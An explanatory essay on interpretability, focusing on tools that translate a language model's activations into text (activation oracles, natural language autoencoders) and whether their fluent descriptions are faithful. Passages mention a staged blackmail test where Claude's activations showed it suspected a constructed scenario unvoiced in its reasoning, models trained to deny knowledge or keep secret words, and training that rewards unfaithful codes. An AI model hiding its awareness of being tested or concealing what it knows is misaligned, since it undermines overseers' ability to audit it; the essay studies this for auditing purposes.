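# Can Translating a Neural Network's Activations into Language Give Reliable Understanding of It?

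## What are activations, and why translate them into language?

Activation translators are language models that turn the internal numbers of another language model into text. A researcher records the numbers that a model computes while it reads a prompt, feeds them to the translator, and gets back a few sentences of English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool, which the company had already used to examine two of its Claude models before releasing them. The work belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. The translations are easy to read but much harder to verify, partly because of what the numbers are.

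### One prompt, layer by layer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model splits this prompt into tokens, here roughly one per word, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. At first, each vector encodes little more than which token it belongs to.

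The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the arithmetic. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector at "webs" can pick up something from "animal" and "spins". The second comes from a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately and often supplies stored facts. If h₂₀ is the vector that leaves layer 20, the next layer computes

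h₂₁ = h₂₀ + a₂₁ + m₂₁

where a₂₁ is the contribution of attention and m₂₁ that of the MLP. Since every layer only adds, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written into it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer for one token: a vector, usually several thousand numbers long.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token, "is", by a fixed matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Another function turns these scores into probabilities. For this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks "8" first.

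*J-Space* (2026), a walk-through on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, runs the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. A person would need the word "spider" to get from the prompt to the answer, though it occurs in neither. The walk-through looks for the word in between with the logit lens, a crude method that takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final matrix to it, skipping the remaining layers. In the lower layers the lens gives filler such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

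The Anthropic researchers built a refinement, the Jacobian lens. Before applying the final matrix, it adjusts the activation by the average effect, measured over a thousand prompts, that a change at that layer has on the model's present and later output. When the lens is applied to Gemma, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25 the list shifts to "legs" and "claws". An intermediate step has left a trace inside the network that no reader of the output would see, and people want to read activations because they contain traces like this.

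### Every number visible, no explanation

People call such models black boxes for two separate reasons. The first is lack of access to the model's internals. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot through a website can study it only by the text that goes in and comes out. The company that runs the model can read every parameter (the billions of fixed numbers set by training) and record every activation that a prompt produces, and so can anyone who downloads an open model like Gemma. They can also overwrite either kind of number and watch what changes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron.

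The other complaint applies even with full access to the model. A prompt of eleven tokens in a model with 34 layers yields 374 activations, on the order of a million numbers, and nothing marks which of them relate to spiders. No one chose these numbers deliberately, either. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

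Looking for a single neuron that represents spiders does not work. Anthropic explained in a May 2024 post that each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, so opening the box "doesn't necessarily help". Quanta Magazine also reports that researchers have found independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and have seen components take over the work of a part that experimenters had switched off. An experiment on one part of a network can therefore succeed and still give a wrong picture of the whole. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanism, for instance to predict what it will do on a new input. A complete printout of the activations does not meet that standard, and whether a readable summary would is a separate question.

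### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

The probe is the oldest of the common tools. It is a simple, usually linear classifier that reads one property from an activation. To build one for spiders, a researcher collects prompts that involve spiders and prompts that do not, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits one weight for each number in the vector. Multiplying each number in a new activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal, sentiment, truth and political beliefs among the properties researchers have located this way. The researcher has to think of the property first, since a probe for spiders won't show that the model is about to lie, and also has to decide what a high score means. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, and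 that an activation can contain information the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues say that even when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, a follow-up experiment is needed to rule out a false alarm.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to name the property in advance. It learns a large set of directions from a collection of activations, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Anthropic extracted millions of these directions, known as features, from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and on pictures of the bridge.

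But the features have no names. To label one, a person or another language model looks at the passages on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment with BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from. They add that the procedure often produces a sensible-looking label even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists common failures of SAEs, including over-interpretation by human labellers and validation too weak to support the claims based on it.

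To test a direction by steering, a researcher adds a vector v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, then runs the remaining layers and sees how the output changes. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a finer intervention on the spider prompt. Exchanging the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations, while leaving the rest alone, changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 factual questions with an unspoken middle step, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer matching that alternative ranked first in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

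That is evidence that the model uses the information, which a probe alone cannot provide. But the experimenter still has to choose the vector, the strength and the layers, and then judge from the changed behaviour what the vector represented. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that turns refusals on and off might not be the only way the model represents refusal.

### What a translator promises

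The older tools produce "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret", according to Anthropic's announcement. A translator is meant to do that interpreting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, says that turning activations into natural language would make a model's internal state "directly legible". It contrasts this with SAEs and the logit lens, which can express an activation only as a weighted mix of items from a fixed list.

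Unlike such a list, sentences can connect two concepts, give a reason, or mention something nobody had thought to build a probe for. In one staged safety test, Claude had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer but did not. Claude mentioned no suspicion of the set-up in its written reasoning, but the translation of its activations included a line that readers can understand without training in linear algebra: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

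The target model is the model whose activations the translator describes. Some translators, called activation oracles, learn to answer questions about an activation. Others, called natural language autoencoders, learn to write descriptions that a second model can use to rebuild the activation. Both kinds are language models too, so they write fluently even when they are wrong.

### Plausible or faithful

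The standard terms for this problem come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that training a text generator on written explanations, then using it to explain another model's decisions, favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. Activation translators have an advantage over that generator because they receive the target model's internal state as input, but this does not ensure that their descriptions of that state are true.

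Suppose a small model has learned to output 8 whenever a question concerns the legs of a small crawling animal. It answers the spider question with 8, and a translator, given the activation at the last word, produces this description: "A trivia question about animal anatomy. The model has identified the spider from its web and is recalling that spiders have eight legs." Most readers would accept this description, which is right about the topic but wrong about why the model answered 8. Rereading it next to the prompt would not expose the error. Asking the model the same question about the insect that lives in an anthill would, because the model would answer 8 again, although ants have six legs.

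The activation might also contain "spider", in a form a probe would find, even though the crude rule produces the answer. The translator's text would then accurately describe what the activation contains but misrepresent how it leads to the answer.

Real models show the same split. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish without being told the language. The paper's lens picked up "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, Claude named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A translation saying that the activation represented Spanish would have been accurate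 in all three tasks. But it would not have explained why Claude kept writing in Spanish, because the writing did not depend on that representation.

Models' explanations of their own answers, which don't involve reading activations, can fail in a similar way. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces a case where a model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. The model chose option B, plausible, and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant implausible, and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Both explanations read well, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

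Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also advised against expecting a yes-or-no answer. An explanation simplifies, so it will miss something on some inputs, and it is more useful to establish how faithful it is and in which cases.

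Translations of activations are especially hard to check because nobody knows independently what an activation encodes. Anthropic says of its own method that "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate". When a translator turns a vector of several thousand numbers into a clear English paragraph, what shows that the paragraph is correct?

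## How do programs that translate activations into text work?

How much to trust a translation depends partly on what the translator learned to do. Every design so far feeds an activation into a language model at a point where the model would normally process a token, and the model then writes text. The first translators, from early 2024, were ordinary language models with no extra training. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders came later and need training, but nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions to train them on.

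### Patching an activation into another prompt

Language models are good at repeating or explaining whatever a prompt contains. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used this ability to read activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model represents at the word "CEO" in some sentence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the activation at "CEO" at a chosen layer.
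2. If necessary, transform the activation, for example to suit a different model.
3. Start running a model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as a question mark.
4. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's vector with the recorded activation, then run the remaining layers and let the model continue the text.

The second prompt determines what kind of information the model outputs. For "CEO", the researchers used a prompt that lists words, each written twice in a row, which encourages the model to name whatever the inserted vector represents. A prompt like "The capital of X is" can be used to get a single fact, and "Tell me facts about X" to get a general description.

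When the researchers patched in the activation for the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, the model first wrote about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later about Alexander. In the early layers, it had apparently not yet combined the words into one name. On twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, patching clearly outperformed trained probes on six and roughly matched them on five, even though it needed no training data.

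The second prompt does not include the original sentence, so anything specific to that sentence must come from the vector. But the layers after the patch still process the vector as usual. If an activation represents France and the second prompt is "The capital of X is", the model may write "Paris" because its later layers look up the capital, even if the activation contained no information about Paris. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals what further computation can decode from a vector, which may be more than the vector stores. This limitation also applies to every later translator.

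Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at around the same time. Their prompts consist of a placeholder and a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had run out of information from the vector. Given the output "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", a reader can't tell whether the activation contained the whole statement or only "Mount Everest", with the rest following because sentences about Everest often continue that way. They therefore gave each word tᵢ a score:

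relevance of tᵢ = P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose the model gives "Mount" a probability of 0.41 with the activation in place and 0.01 without it. The score is 0.40, so the word depends heavily on the activation. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.80 with the activation and 0.79 without it, its score is 0.01, and it comes almost entirely from the words "popular tourist" before it. A high score doesn't mean a word is correct, because a model that translates an activation incorrectly will also write words that it would not have written without it.

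Another, more basic reason untrained patching is unreliable is that it usually inserts a middle-layer vector near the bottom of the network, where the surrounding vectors encode little more than single tokens. The model wasn't trained to handle this, because middle-layer vectors normally occur only in its middle layers.

### Training on questions with known answers

The obvious remedy is to train a model for the task. In *LatentQA* (2026, first posted in December 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt did this by creating situations in which they already knew something about the target model's state.

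One of their examples is the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", to which the target model replies "It be blue, matey". Since the researchers wrote the instruction, they know that the right answer to the question "How will the assistant speak?" is "Like a pirate". They record the target model's activations and feed them, along with the question, to a translator that starts as a copy of the target model. Training then adjusts the translator's parameters to increase

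log P(answer | activations, question)

averaged over the whole dataset. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote most of the material, including the instructions, the conversations, and the questions and answers. The final set had 16,732 examples, in which the target model received a goal, a persona or some piece of information.

In this set-up, the translator could take the shortcut of reading off the instruction, because the activation at the word "pirate" encodes that word almost directly. For part of the training data, the researchers therefore withheld the instruction's activations and supplied only those from "What color is the sky?". Attention has already carried information about the pirate into these later tokens, so the translator can still find the answer.

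Pan and colleagues tested the translator on conversations in which a hidden instruction told the target model to play a famous person who had not appeared in the translator's training. The translator had to identify the person using only activations from the user's side of the conversation. Its accuracy was 76 percentage points higher than SelfIE's on an easy list of people and 77 points higher on a harder list of scientists. Barez and colleagues say the training solves the mismatch that affects untrained patching, but they list generalisation to other activations as an open difficulty.

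The answers in this dataset are "known" only in the sense that the researchers know what instruction the model received. They don't know whether the particular activations they feed to the translator contain that instruction. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the answers are hard to retrieve from the activations. When the information is missing, the translator can lower its training loss only by guessing, or by working out what the input text probably was and answering from that. Bauer and colleagues suspect the dataset encouraged both behaviors, along with vague answers that are hard to prove wrong.

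### Activation oracles and varied training data

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the question-and-answer format but greatly widened the training data. They wanted a translator that could handle any question, including questions about kinds of activations it had never seen. Their mixture had about a million examples:

- 64,000 came from the LatentQA questions about a model's instructions.
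- 336,000 were yes-or-no questions based on seven existing collections of labelled text. For the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy", the question might be "Is this statement true?", with the answer "No".
- 600,000 asked the oracle to write the tokens that came just before or just after the activations it received. Any text provides its own answers to this task, so nobody has to label anything.

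An oracle's prompt names the layer that the activations came from, then has one placeholder for each activation, then the question: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes this prompt, the program changes the vector at each placeholder near the bottom of the network:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 400, the formula shrinks v to length 10 without changing its direction, then adds it to h. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, but this way they are all added at the same strength. Rescaling also discards any information the target model encoded in the length. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h, as in LatentQA, but at the layer they wanted to use, this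 made the vectors grow about 100,000-fold during training.

The variety of the data mattered as well as the amount. An oracle trained on only one kind of task can learn habits that fail on others. For example, when the researchers always took activations from the same position near the end of a text, the oracle generalised poorly, so they began to vary the position. They also compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples each. One contained only instruction questions and yes-or-no questions, while in the other, 60% of the examples involved predicting nearby text. The oracle trained on the second mixture did better on most measures, even though that mixture included far fewer questions and answers. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

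Variety also made training more dependable. In one test, oracles had to identify a user's gender from the activations of a model trained to act on that gender while denying that it knew it. Oracles trained only on the instruction questions were right 91% of the time with the best learning rate (which controls the size of each training step), but only 65% with the second best. Oracles trained on the full mixture were much less sensitive to the learning rate. This robustness is useful because auditors train an oracle on an ordinary model's activations, then apply it to altered copies of that model.

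Bauer and colleagues later replaced the LatentQA questions with ones designed to discourage guessing. They had a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split the target model's written reasoning into an earlier and a later part, then write a question about the later part, such as which method the model is about to try. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text but one that might be answerable from the earlier activations. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance level, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, including using activations from five neighbouring layers and injecting them more strongly, raised it to 0.435. The new questions still depend on a language model's judgement of what the activations probably contain.

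### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Someone who doesn't read Finnish can roughly check a Finnish translation by having a second translator turn it back into English. If the result is close to the original, the Finnish text must have preserved most of the information. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, apply this idea to activations. The main part of their training needs no known answers, because the activation itself serves as the answer.

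An NLA has two parts. The verbalizer is a language model with the same architecture as the target model. It always gets the same prompt, which asks for a description in four or five short snippets. The activation, scaled by a fixed factor, replaces one token's starting vector, and the verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It receives the description but not the activation. A final learned step converts its vector at the last token into a prediction, ĥ, of the original activation h.

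Training tries to make the prediction as close as possible to the original. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. With vectors of only two numbers, if h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.5, 0.7), the squared distance is (0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.02. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

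A loss is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The simplest baseline ignores the text and always predicts the mean activation, h̄. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how much of that baseline's error the NLA removes:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose that guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces this to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and a reconstructor that did no better than guessing the mean would score 0. The FVE measures only how closely the reconstructed vectors match the originals, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the text are true.

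### Why the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning

The two parts learn differently. The reconstructor turns text into numbers, and the correct numbers are available for every description. If a predicted number is slightly too high, training uses calculus to adjust each parameter in the direction that lowers it. This is ordinary regression, as in fitting a line to points.

The verbalizer has no correct text to imitate. The error also can't flow back through its words in the same way, because words are discrete, and no one can shift "spider" one percent of the way towards "insect" to see whether the reconstruction improves. The verbalizer therefore learns through reinforcement learning, which here means trial and error. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description into a vector. Training then makes descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction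 errors more likely and those that lead to larger errors less likely.

Suppose four descriptions of one activation produce errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20. The average is 0.15, so training would raise the probability of the first description and lower that of the last. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used groups of eight descriptions in this way over 500 rounds of training in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The reconstructor also takes a regression step in each round, so it keeps adapting to what the verbalizer writes.

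This arrangement could easily produce gibberish. If some string of odd symbols happened to help the reconstructor, the verbalizer would learn to write it. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward. In simplified form, the verbalizer's training maximises

−‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL

where β sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, it compares the probabilities that the verbalizer now gives to each next token with those it gave just after the warm start, the supervised training that comes before reinforcement learning. A warm-started verbalizer almost never writes strings of odd symbols, so adopting them would incur a heavy penalty. A fluent but false sentence, on the other hand, costs very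 little.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that "nothing in this objective" requires the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Readable text could also be wrong. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" whenever an activation represented a spider, and the reconstructor learned to turn "teapot" back into the spider activation, the loss would be low even though every description was wrong. The penalty does not rule out a private code of this kind.

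Descriptions can also achieve a low loss by copying the input. Because the reconstructor consists of the target model's own early and middle layers, it can recompute much of an activation from the text that produced it. The 500-token limit prevents descriptions from copying the longer training texts in full, but they do sometimes quote sentences from the input. Bazzani and Mossing give copying as an example of a degenerate solution to the training objective. They also found that some information useful to auditors, such as the mathematical technique behind an answer, became less common in the descriptions after the first 100 rounds, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that such information may improve reconstruction too little to be included in a short text.

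### A warm start made of guesses

The loss doesn't require readable descriptions, so the verbalizer gets its way of writing mostly from the warm start. An untrained copy of the target model produces nonsense when a middle-layer activation replaces a token's starting vector, so the researchers first had to train it on example descriptions, though they had no true ones to use.

Instead, they took passages of ordinary text, cut each one off at a random point, and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text without the activation, and asked it to imagine a language model predicting what comes next and to focus on what that model "must be 'thinking about'" at the cut. Claude's summary listed the four or five features it considered most important, and the last one always described the end of the text. They trained the verbalizer to produce this summary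 from the activation, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary.

One of the passages was about a political purge in Korea in 1519 and broke off partway through a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed, which is almost certainly right. It also wrote that the account of a cabinet meeting that followed would probably include direct dialogue. Claude had no access to the target model's activations, and no one checked whether the model represented that expectation at that point. The verbalizer learned to write both statements in the same confident tone.

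Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They chose it so that the verbalizer would start out writing roughly the kind of text they eventually wanted. To limit the biases, they used mainly ordinary documents and few conversations with an assistant, since Claude might have brought assumptions about how an assistant thinks. They did not study the effect carefully. The finished NLAs still produce short paragraphs with topic headings, which was the style of Claude's summaries.

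After the warm start, FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer can reach this level without describing the model's reasoning, because an activation depends on the text before it, and a decent summary of that text already narrows down what the activation could be. Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Progress slows during training, with each doubling of the number of steps adding about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Training the activation oracle for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, took 90 processor-hours on slightly newer chips.

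Researchers outside Anthropic can examine the results themselves. Hugging Face hosts *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, a verbalizer for a small Qwen model that has an FVE of 0.752 on text like its training data. Anthropic also provided NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can try on the website Neuronpedia.

An NLA of the original design reads one layer at one token, so it can miss what the model represents elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing noticed this with several models trained to keep a secret word. Their NLA was trained only on layer 24, yet it revealed some of the words more often when given activations from earlier layers. Their improved version receives 28 layers at once, together with a weighted combination of the activations at earlier tokens. A brief final phase of training also rewards statements that a judge model can verify. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer-24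 activation, so training does not directly reward describing what the other layers contain.

### Chalnev's version

A researcher named Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design and called it Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. It also trains a verbalizer and a reconstructor together, with a penalty to keep the language coherent. The main difference is the warm start. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that Chalnev used LatentQA-style questions and the prediction of surrounding tokens, whereas Anthropic's researchers used descriptions written by another model.

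Chalnev found the outputs often plausible, but judged that they were usually guesses about the surrounding text and poor descriptions of the activation itself. In one word problem, Alice gives apples to Bob. For the activation at the word "She", the verbalizer produced text about a girl named Sarah giving away marbles. It had recovered the fact that a female character was handing over a number of objects, then filled in the name and objects with likely alternatives. A reader who saw only the translation could not tell which parts came from the activation.

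The descriptions also left out information that the activation did contain. Chalnev recorded activations just after short multiplication problems such as "4 * 7 =". When the answer had two digits, none of the 50 descriptions gave it correctly, though about half contained the right first digit. A linear probe on the same activations got the first digit right every time. Even a correct answer would not have shown that the target model had computed it, because a verbalizer that recovers "4 * 7" from the activation can do the multiplication itself.

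These early results came from a small model, with descriptions limited to 128 tokens, so the error rates may not apply to Anthropic's larger systems. The comparison of warm starts is more informative. Chalnev suspected that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever kind of text the verbalizer starts with, because the reconstructor learns to work with that kind of text. A verbalizer that starts by guessing the input would get better at guessing it, and one that starts by describing a model's thoughts would keep doing that. If so, an NLA's output reading like a report of thoughts is weak evidence that it is one, because the researchers chose that style before the verbalizer had learned to reconstruct anything.

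### Open descriptions and direct questions

Unlike an activation oracle, which answers specific questions, an NLA describes an activation without being asked one, so it can bring up something nobody was looking for. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the model switched languages, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples. It is hard to see what question to an oracle would have given them the same lead.

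Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own account of activation oracles, which cannot reveal the answers to questions that "we don't know to ask". An open description is also incomplete, because it has room for only a few snippets and training favours whatever helps most with reconstruction. The activation may contain signs of deception that the description leaves out because they contributed little to the score. An auditor who already suspects something specific may therefore do better to ask about it directly.

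A direct question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the target model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible yes even when the activation contains only a few weak hints of this, or none. The word "Russian" is better evidence when it appears in an unprompted description, because no question had suggested it to the verbalizer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. One wording asked why the assistant had given its answer, while another asked whether it had answered "out of ethical concern", which supplies a motive that the oracle only has to confirm. In another case, the target model had received a request about bypassing electronic locks, and an oracle asked to explain the response invented a story about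 how memorable a brand name was. The researchers found such confabulations harder to untangle than those in open descriptions, because the oracle builds them around the question.

Oracles can also lean towards one answer whatever the question is. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often defaulted to "No". On a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, one such oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when one case where "Yes" was correct and one where "No" was correct were picked at random, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the first case 83% of the time. It had extracted useful information from the activations that didn't show in its one-word answers. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles never learned to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when they have little evidence for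 it.

Both kinds of translator can make inferences that the target model never made. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has registered several details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to identify people's backgrounds might make that inference itself and report that the model believes the user is Irish. A verbalizer could do the same without being asked a question. Its descriptions are also partly shaped by its warm start, which trained it to look for the features that Claude had predicted a language model would use.

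The two approaches can also be combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from several stages of NLA training and trained them further on the LatentQA questions. The resulting oracles did better than one made from Claude Opus 4.6 with no earlier training on activations. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and verbalizers taken right after the warm start sometimes did better than those trained longer. A simpler alternative that took less compute to train often did about as well. Its only earlier training was to reproduce the text that came just before an activation, and its most heavily trained versions sometimes reproduced that text instead of answering the question. The researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all these tests, so a translator could do well on them by recovering little more than the input.

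## Can a model be readable without being understood?

Fluent translations can give people the impression that they understand a model when they do not. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A translator is itself a neural network, and nobody understands how it works.
2. Its training rewards text for something other than being true.
3. People can learn how a model works from a text only if they have some reason to believe the text.
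4. Readable text alone therefore does not amount to understanding.

Few people would dispute that readers need a reason to believe what they read. The claims that translators are so opaque and that their training ignores truth take longer to settle. The word "alone" in the conclusion leaves open the possibility that a translation backed by other evidence could teach people something.

### A translator is another network

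Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, agree with critics that the method is opaque. They call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". They cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given statement, or rule out that the verbalizer added an inference of its own. A linear probe is easier to check because a researcher can look up which numbers in the activation raised its score.

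To examine a verbalizer closely, a researcher would have to explain why a large language model wrote a particular sentence, which is the problem that led people to build such translators. Translating the verbalizer's own activations would take another verbalizer, and the same doubt would apply to that one.

The premise is true, but it does not show that any translation is wrong. It means that we cannot verify a sentence by tracing how the translator produced it, so the support has to come from how training selects sentences or from evidence outside the translator.

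### Identifying a state without explaining it

How much training rewards truth depends on the kind of translator. Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so their training rewards true answers, but only to questions that researchers could already answer by other means. An NLA is rewarded only for text that helps to recover the activation, so its training doesn't directly reward truth.

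Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld examine what this reward leaves out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the state by giving the reconstructor the activation's approximate location, while the second explains what the state does.

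Suppose the reconstructor gets everything it needs from the words "sorry" and "unfortunately". Deleting the explanation then leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstructed vector. The loss does not measure what the model does next. An experiment on the model could distinguish the true explanation from the false one. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter.

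Šekrst and Geld compare the description to a witness's account that can pick a suspect out of a line-up but cannot establish what the suspect did that night. Chalnev's early system turned Alice and her apples into Sarah and her marbles, yet its descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Chalnev took this result mainly as a sign "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

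A claim can help identify an activation without being true of it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a claim grounded if the reconstruction depends on it, and assesses separately whether it is true of the activation. For the spider prompt, "an animal with many legs" might be both. "Teapot", in the private code imagined earlier, would be grounded but false. A correct remark that the prompt is in English would be true but ungrounded if the reconstructor ignored it, and an invented quotation that the reconstructor ignored would be neither. Meeting both criteria shows only that a claim is right about what the activation contains. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether the claim describes the computation that follows.

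Identifying a state and explaining it are not always as distinct as in the example about bad news, because some states may be easiest to identify by their effects. If an activation mostly encodes that the next word will be "Austin", then "about to write Austin" both identifies it and correctly predicts what it does. In such cases, the reward for reconstruction favours a true account of the state's role. But the verbalizer earns that reward because its words point to the right vector, so a reader cannot tell from the score which explanations also describe the state's role correctly.

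### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A useful check on an explanation must be able to prove it wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran such a check on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might reach this answer as a person would, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

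To find out, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model by training a network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of Claude's MLP blocks. The transcoder uses 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. They then drew an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, a diagram whose nodes are active features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another's activation.

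After the researchers removed minor nodes from the graph and grouped similar ones, one path ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another ran from "capital" to a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both paths led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut was operating alongside the two-step route.

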